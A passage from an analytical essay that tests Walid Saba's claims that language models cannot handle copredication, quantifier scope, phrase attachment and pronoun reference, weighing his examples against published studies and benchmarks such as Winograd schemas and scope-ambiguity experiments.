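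Several of his other answers are correct without qualification. "Olga is a beautiful dancer" can praise Olga's looks or her dancing, so a model's answer is incomplete if it gives only one reading. An expert in classical Italian music need not be an expert in classical music generally.

### The argument from unlimited combinations

Saba's argument that networks handle only values was about swapping names. He has a second argument for permanent failure, which he gives for copredication in the BLOG@CACM post:

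1. The copredications that people can make are in theory infinite.
2. Training text is finite, so some copredications will always be "out of distribution", meaning unlike anything in the training data.
3. Neural networks cannot make meaningful predictions about such cases.
4. So LLMs will never properly understand copredication.

The first premise is plausible. The second conflates being absent from the training text with being unlike anything in it. A combination can be absent and still resemble many that are there. Most long sentences are absent from the training text, and models deal with new sentences all the time. People also learn from a finite amount of language, so finite experience alone can't rule out understanding. The argument also doesn't explain the failure that Saba reports, because sentences like "Barcelona beat Real Madrid", which use city names for teams, appear in sports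 pages every day.

The third premise is testable. Ross, Davidson and Kim (2024), in *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?*, asked models and people questions such as "Is a fake concert still a concert?" The answer depends on the adjective, the noun and the situation. A concert that a band invents for its tax returns is not a concert, but a fundraiser that a political party disguises as a concert by hiring a real band is one. Of the 798 adjective-noun pairs in the study, 180 never appeared in C4, a large collection of web text that the researchers used as a stand-in for the models' undisclosed training data.

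For 28 of the pairs, they supplied short stories that settled the answer. These were the shares of expected answers:

| | Frequent pairs | Pairs absent from C4 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 85% | 83% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 80% | 83% |
| People | 80% | 79% |

Only six of the absent pairs had stories, with two stories each, so 83% means ten correct answers out of twelve. The larger test, with all 798 pairs and no stories, is more convincing. People often disagreed in that test, so Ross and colleagues compared the spread of a model's answers with that of human answers. The best model came reasonably close on about 75% of pairs, and the frequency of a pair made no significant difference. It did badly on odd cases such as "homemade cat". These models are now old, but Saba meant his argument to apply to all neural networks, including those available when he made it.

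Saba might reply that the models find a similar pair and copy the answer, like his robot that does sums by looking for the most similar example. Ross, Davidson and Kim (2025), in *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?*, built a program that works much like this. To decide whether a counterfeit scarf is a scarf, it looks up human ratings for similar pairs, such as "counterfeit watch". On a scale where 0 means the same spread of answers as people and 1 means no overlap, the program scored 0.25 on unfamiliar pairs and the best LLM scored 0.17. The program had only 279 familiar pairs to draw on, and more might have narrowed the gap. But its successes and failures also matched the LLM's poorly, which suggests the LLM was doing something else.

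Adjective-noun pairs are not copredications, but a more recent experiment comes closer. *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (Bonial, Post and colleagues, 2026) used invented nouns, so no model could have seen them before. One item compares two passages. In the first, four sentences present a "glempkit" as a container: Jim rinses it, puts it on the stove, corks it and lifts it by the rim. Then he sips it, so the reader has to treat the glempkit as a drink. The second passage presents a "tropmir" as a substance and then has Jim chip it, as if it were a container. People chose the glempkit passage as more natural 94% of the time.

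GPT-5.4 made the same choice 75% of the time, and Qwen3-32B, which the researchers scored by the probability it gave to each passage, did so 85% of the time. Several smaller models scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, so size seems to matter, contrary to Saba's claim that the limit is independent of scale. GPT-5.4 reached 90% with familiar words such as "bottle", so new combinations are harder for it, which supports a weaker version of Saba's argument. The test only measures whether a model can tell which passage sounds more natural, and a model could do this without being able to say what Jim drank.

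Bonial and colleagues also found that models clearly failed to generalize a rule about adjectives. English speakers say "the cat is asleep" but avoid "the asleep cat", and they partly extend this to invented adjectives such as "asneld". Models avoided putting the real adjectives before a noun but didn't avoid this with the invented ones, even though they could nearly always identify which invented words belonged with "asleep".

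### Saba's alternative

Saba's symbolic remedy is an ontology, an explicit catalog of the kinds of thing there are. In the 2023 paper, Saba writes `app(p, c)` when people can sensibly say property p of things of kind c. His examples include:

- `app(OLD, entity)`
- `app(HEAVY, physical)`
- `app(HUNGRY, living)`
- `app(ARTICULATE, human)`

For each property, a program collects the set of kinds the property applies to, then compares the sets. Anything people can call articulate they can also call hungry, but not the other way round, so humans must be a subtype of living things. People can assemble computers, cars and couches, but only computers and cars can run, so all three must share a general type, with couches on a separate branch from the other two.

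A system with such a catalog could detect the problem with the loud omelet, because only a person can want a beer and an omelet is food. It would then look for the usual relation between people and food, which is eating, and interpret the phrase as the person eating the omelet. It would detect a similar clash when a place is said to vote. People could inspect each step, which is an advantage over an LLM.

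The catalog could record that "fake watch" and "fake dollar bill" both make sense, but not that a fake watch is usually still a watch while a fake dollar bill is not a dollar bill. A Harvard dissertation, *Artificial intelligence and fake reefs*, concludes that no particular class of adjectives cancels the noun in this way. A system would need rules for how each adjective combines with each noun, as well as a list of permitted pairs.

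Saba's use of GPT-4 to fill the catalog doesn't necessarily contradict his view of LLMs. He can treat GPT-4 as a summary of how people write, much as a lexicographer uses a collection of texts without supposing that they understand anything. In the June 2024 paper, he accordingly puts "learned" in quotation marks when describing prompts that draw out what an LLM has picked up about books.

Using GPT-4 in this way fits less well with Saba's claim that the model failed on the omelet because it doesn't "know" that eating is the most salient relation between people and food. He would do better to argue that models have much of the knowledge but don't reliably use it. The results for "asneld" fit this argument, but models can differ in how reliably they use knowledge, so it gives little support to a claim about what they can "never" do.

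In practice, GPT-4's answers also conflict with Saba's own judgments. They readily allow a book to be called scholarly, while he rejects calling a talk informed. If he accepts GPT-4's answers, his catalog will allow readings he marks as errors, but if he overrules them, it will rest on his own intuitions, which is the top-down method he says failed for decades.

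## Ambiguity settled by common sense: quantifiers, phrase attachment and pronouns

Grammar often allows a sentence two meanings, and readers use what they know about the world to choose between them. In "I ate the pizza with a fork" and "I ate the pizza with olives", the last phrase could describe either the eating or the pizza. People know what forks and olives are for, so they rarely notice the ambiguity. In the September 2023 paper, Saba argues that LLMs get such sentences wrong because they lack this knowledge.

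### How many states?

Words such as "every", "some" and "a" are quantifiers. When a sentence contains two of them, its meaning can depend on which one the reader applies first, and linguists call this order the quantifiers' scope. Saba's main example is "Every senator in a key electoral state voted for the amendment", which has two readings:

- One state: there is a particular key state, and every senator in it voted for the amendment.
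 ∃s [key(s) ∧ ∀x ((senator(x) ∧ in(x, s)) → voted(x))]
- All key states: everyone who is a senator in any key state voted for the amendment.
 ∀x [(senator(x) ∧ ∃s (key(s) ∧ in(x, s))) → voted(x)]

The arrow means "if … then". In the first formula, "there is a state" comes first, so all the senators have to be in the same state. In the second, it comes after "every senator", so each senator can be in a different one. If seven key states had two US senators each, two votes would be enough to make the first reading true, but the second would need all fourteen.

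Saba asked how many states the sentence referred to, and the model answered one, because "a key electoral state" is singular. Saba is probably right that most speakers would understand several states. But American states also have senates, and the sentence could easily open a news story about one of them. Even the reading with several states doesn't specify a number, so the best answer to Saba's question would be "all the key ones, however many there are".

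"A journalist from the BBC is always present in every civil war" is a better test. The readings again differ only in order:

- ∃j [journalist(j) ∧ ∀w (war(w) → present(j, w))]: one journalist goes to all the wars.
- ∀w [war(w) → ∃j (journalist(j) ∧ present(j, w))]: each war has a journalist, perhaps a different one each time.

The model chose the first reading, again because "a" is singular. Nobody could report from every civil war, so this is a clear mistake.

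The model was also wrong about "Next week Susan is going to be married to some cowboy from Arizona". When Saba asked whether this meant a specific cowboy, it answered that any cowboy would do. A woman whose wedding is next week has almost certainly chosen the groom, but the model left out "next week" when it repeated the sentence in its answer. Saba points out that an unknown cowboy would be plausible if the sentence began with "someday".

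In all these answers the model seems to have relied on the word "a" or "some" and ignored the situation. In *Scope Ambiguities in Large Language Models* (2024), Kamath, Schuster and colleagues checked whether models generally did this. They tested models from GPT-2 to GPT-4 on almost 1,000 ambiguous sentences and asked people which readings they preferred. They explain the role of knowledge with two sentences that have the same grammar. If every conference attendee ate a Big Mac, there were many Big Macs, but if every attendee attended a networking event, there was probably one event. They cite a 2001 paper by Saba and Jean-Pierre Corriveau for the point that choosing a reading takes world knowledge.

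Kamath and colleagues' first experiment used 153 sentences, mostly from the logic puzzles in an American law school admission test, and kept only those on which at least 75% of people agreed. The model saw a sentence and two statements, each compatible with only one reading, and chose the likelier statement. GPT-4 picked the reading that most people preferred 98% of the time, compared with 90% for individual people. When the ambiguous sentence was removed, GPT-4 still got 75%, because some of the statements were more plausible on their own. So the score partly reflects good guessing, but the sentence clearly made a difference. On a larger set of 837 sentences GPT-4 got 96%, although it had helped to write that set.

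This is hard to reconcile with Saba's explanation. GPT-4 did equally well whichever quantifier had to come first, so it can't have been treating every "a" as "one" or just following the word order. It was also the leading model when Saba ran his tests.

The second experiment tested whether models register that both readings exist. "Bachi usually meets two professors" can continue with "He likes those two professors" (the same pair every time) or "It's a different pair each time". An unambiguous control sentence, such as "There are two professors whom Bachi usually meets", allows only the first continuation. Call the ambiguous sentence S, the control C, and the continuations F₁ and F₂. A model that registers the ambiguity should favor F₁ over F₂ less strongly after S than after C. Kamath and colleagues measured the difference as

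α = log [P(F₁|C) / P(F₂|C)] − log [P(F₁|S) / P(F₂|S)]

where P(F₁|C) is the probability that the model gives to F₁ after C. A positive α means that the model leaves more room for the second reading when the sentence allows it. In the larger version of this experiment, with 110 sentences, every model had a positive average. The best GPT-3.5 model was positive on 90% of sentences, and its scores correlated moderately with human judgments (0.48). But GPT-2's smallest version, a very weak model, was positive on 80%. Kamath and colleagues suggest that grammatical clues made many of these items easy, so a positive α needn't involve much knowledge of the world. They couldn't include GPT-4, because OpenAI did not release the probabilities.

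GPT-4 did much worse when the researchers asked it directly what a sentence could mean. They took some of the sentences from the second experiment and had models judge statements about them, such as that a sentence "can only" have a certain meaning. GPT-4 got 64% right, where guessing would get about 50%. These sentences were more evenly balanced than those in the first experiment, which may account for some of the drop. Still, a model that usually picks the sensible reading can be poor at answering questions about readings, and Saba's "How many states are we referring to here?" is partly a question about readings.

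### The briefcase and the truck

A phrase that begins with a preposition, such as "with olives", can attach to different parts of a sentence. Saba's first example is "Put the book on the table in the briefcase":

- Put [the book on the table] [in the briefcase]: take the book that is on the table and place it in the briefcase.
- Put [the book] [on the table in the briefcase]: place the book on a table that is inside the briefcase.

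The model chose the second reading and explained that the table was inside the briefcase. A table doesn't normally fit in a briefcase, so only the first reading makes sense, and Saba is right that this example has a single correct answer.

That isn't true of "The gangsters decided to sell the shotguns in the U-Haul truck" (U-Haul rents out moving trucks). In the model's answer, "in the U-Haul truck" specified where the sale would happen. Saba thinks the phrase is much more likely to specify which shotguns they would sell. But gangsters have good reason to sell guns out of sight, and they could do that in the back of a rented truck. If they sell them there, the guns are in the truck on both readings. The answer should perhaps have mentioned the other reading, but the one it gave was reasonable.

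A stricter test is to ask for both structures. In *Large linguistic models*, Beguš, Dabkowski and Rhodes (2023) had models draw syntactic trees, diagrams that show which words group together. The 2025 version of the paper used 30 newly written ambiguous sentences of 13 types, including phrase attachment. One was "Eliza wanted her cast out", which can mean that Eliza wanted a plaster cast removed or that she wanted a woman expelled. Three graduate students in linguistics graded the trees by majority vote.

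OpenAI's o1, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, drew correct trees for 63% of the sentences. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 drew them for at most 33%. All four models almost always recognized that the sentences were ambiguous, but every sentence was, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. The trees are more informative because it would be hard to draw two correct ones for a sentence without telling its readings apart. A wrong tree doesn't prove misunderstanding, though, since most competent speakers of English couldn't draw these trees.

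*GPT-5 can parse headlines!*, a September 2025 post on the linguistics blog Language Log, describes a trial of GPT-5, OpenAI's main model in the second half of 2025. The post began with a Guardian headline about West Point, the US military academy, canceling a ceremony to honor Tom Hanks. A reader of the blog had at first thought that West Point canceled the ceremony as a way of honoring Hanks. The blogger simplified the headline and asked GPT-5 to draw a parse tree. GPT-5 drew two, one for each reading, and marked the intended one as the most natural. The blogger judged both trees correct, "or at least close enough". The post also mentions that in August GPT-5 had written scope ambiguities in correct predicate logic, the notation used above for the senators and the journalist.

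Like Saba's, these are individual replies that one person picked and judged, and the blogger adds "At least sometimes…" under the title. They still count against "never", because a single success refutes a claim that something cannot happen, provided it wasn't luck. Luck seems unlikely here, because GPT-5 gave the second reading even though the request was for only one tree.

### Who is "he"?

Reference resolution means working out whom or what a pronoun stands for. In each of these items from the July 2024 paper, Saba says that the model picked the wrong person:

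- Mary asks Sara when the library closes, and "she" always goes there. Saba's answer is Sara, because a regular visitor would know the closing time.
- A teenager shoots a policeman, and "he" tries to escape. Saba's answer is the policeman, who would want to escape further injuries.
- John has written a thesis, and "he" could be either John or Dr. Smith. Saba's answer is Dr. Smith, who may not have read the thesis yet, while John surely has.

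The thesis item is the soundest of these. In the library item, Mary could be asking because she goes there all the time and doesn't want to find the door locked. The policeman is the better answer if the aim is to escape further injury, but people who shoot policemen also tend to run away. Saba grants that grammar may favor the teenager, and suggests that the model relied on a statistical link between shooting and escaping. A human reader could rely on the same link, and that would count as common sense.

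The answer to another item, about students, teachers and animals, depends on who was asking the questions. Saba says there "should not be any ambiguity" that it was the students, but asking students questions is a large part of a teacher's job.

An earlier pronoun test, the Winograd schema challenge, deals with some of these problems. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed it in 2011 and named it after an example by Terry Winograd. Each schema is a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two, and the difference changes which noun the pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big," "it" refers to the trophy, but changing "big" to "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase. A program that always picks the first noun, or the noun that appears more often in text, gets one of the pair wrong. Levesque intended the schemas to be easy for people and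 hard for a program without common sense.

Winograd schemas were hard for computers for a few years. In a 2016 contest, the best program got 58% of the pronoun questions right. By 2019, a fine-tuned version of RoBERTa, a neural network far smaller than today's LLMs, was getting about 90% on the standard collection of 273 questions. By then the schemas had been on the web for years, and models train on web text. OpenAI found 132 of them in the training data of GPT-3 (2020), although the model scored only slightly lower on the questions that showed no overlap with that data. A newer collection, WinoGrande, has about 44,000 questions, filtered to remove those that simple word associations could answer. GPT-4 got 87.5% on it in 2023, and people get about 94%. Leaked answers can't account for all of this improvement, but most researchers stopped treating the original schemas as a useful test of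 common sense.

Saba comes close to writing a schema of his own. In one item, Mary asks Sara what "she" needs to bring to a party, and the model answers that "she" is Sara. Saba says it should be Mary, because people ask what they themselves need to bring. He adds that Sara would have been right if Mary had asked what "she" was going to bring, but he gives no result for that version. Running both versions would have been informative, because a model that answered "Sara" twice would be ignoring the difference in wording, while one that switched would be using the knowledge Saba thinks it lacks.

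In 2023, two products that ran on GPT-4 reportedly gave different answers when users asked what "it" stood for in "The cat fed the kitten because it was hungry". ChatGPT said the cat. Microsoft's Bing chatbot said the word could mean either animal but most likely meant the kitten, since a mother cat would feed her hungry young. ChatGPT reportedly switched to the kitten when a user asked whether it was sure, though asking that hints that something is wrong. The difference between the products could come from the instructions or extra training that each company added, or from chance. Either way, ChatGPT's first answer was poor evidence of what GPT-4 knew about cats.

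### Later models

Models now rarely fail questions that people find easy. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 such questions in November. Each starting question had to be simple to explain, solvable without expertise and embarrassing to get wrong. At least one of five models from earlier in the year also had to fail it at least once in four tries. Kelly and colleagues then built families of four closely related questions.

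The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 86% when they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and all versions of a question. Visual perception, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming, accounted for 73% of the wrong answers from all the models. Saba's items are all text, so most of these errors have little bearing on his tests. But the exam is indirect evidence about his items, because it isn't aimed at ambiguous sentences and only 16 of its questions are in the commonsense and physical reasoning category.

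The trick questions in SimpleBench, a text-only benchmark, are more like Saba's tests. It has more than 200 multiple-choice questions on topics such as social situations and the movement of objects. Its makers have crossed out their statement that people outperformed every model they had tested, along with the words "Still Surpasses" in the site's subtitle. The human score of 83.7% comes from only nine people.

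The gap between 97% and perfect consistency matters for the use Saba has in mind, turning text into a database. If a model misreads 3% of sentences, a thousand sentences will produce about thirty errors, and nobody will know which entries are wrong.

*Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT*, by Murphy, Leivada and colleagues (2025), reports less favourable results. The team included Vittoria Dentella, who led the earlier comparison of seven models with 400 people. They gave OpenAI's o3-mini-high 26 prompts, three times each. The model did pass the pronoun questions. For example, it gave a reasonable answer about who "they" were in "Teachers were nice but professors were mean, they were likely moody".

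To test quantifier scope, Murphy and colleagues used a sentence about six chairs evenly spaced around a circular table. The model correctly chose the reading with one table, but they faulted it for not explaining how the chairs could be at different tables. The prompt had only asked which reading was more likely, and it is hard to imagine anyone taking the sentence to mean several tables.

The clear failures concerned grammar. When told to write an ungrammatical sentence, the model wrote a strange but grammatical one. It also accepted "Fewer athletes have been to Beijing than I have", which sounds fine until the reader tries to work out what it means. Out of 16 sentences, it rejected all 11 ungrammatical ones but also three of the five that Murphy and colleagues count as grammatical. One was "Jimmy expected himself to win Saul", which they accept because Saul might be a prize, such as a pet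 or a portrait. Plenty of people would reject it too, and the study had no human participants for comparison.

These results differ mainly because the tasks differ. Kelly and colleagues ask for a short answer that anyone can check, while Murphy and colleagues ask models to judge grammar, make deliberate mistakes and give explanations, and also grade their reasoning. Few people who speak English well could produce two linked violations of different grammatical rules, as one prompt required. The models also differ. OpenAI released o3-mini in early 2025 as a smaller, cheaper model, and it is nearly two years older than the best systems in the 2026 exam.

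The contrast with Beguş and colleagues is sharper, because they also asked for grammatical analysis but reached a much more favorable conclusion about a model from the same period. They wrote 30 sentences for each syntactic task and counted the successes. Murphy and colleagues began with easy prompts and moved on to ones that caused trouble, sometimes following up a bad answer with further requests. The findings are compatible, because a model that draws correct trees for 63% of ambiguous sentences still gets more than a third of them wrong, so a critic can find many failures even though most of the trees are correct.
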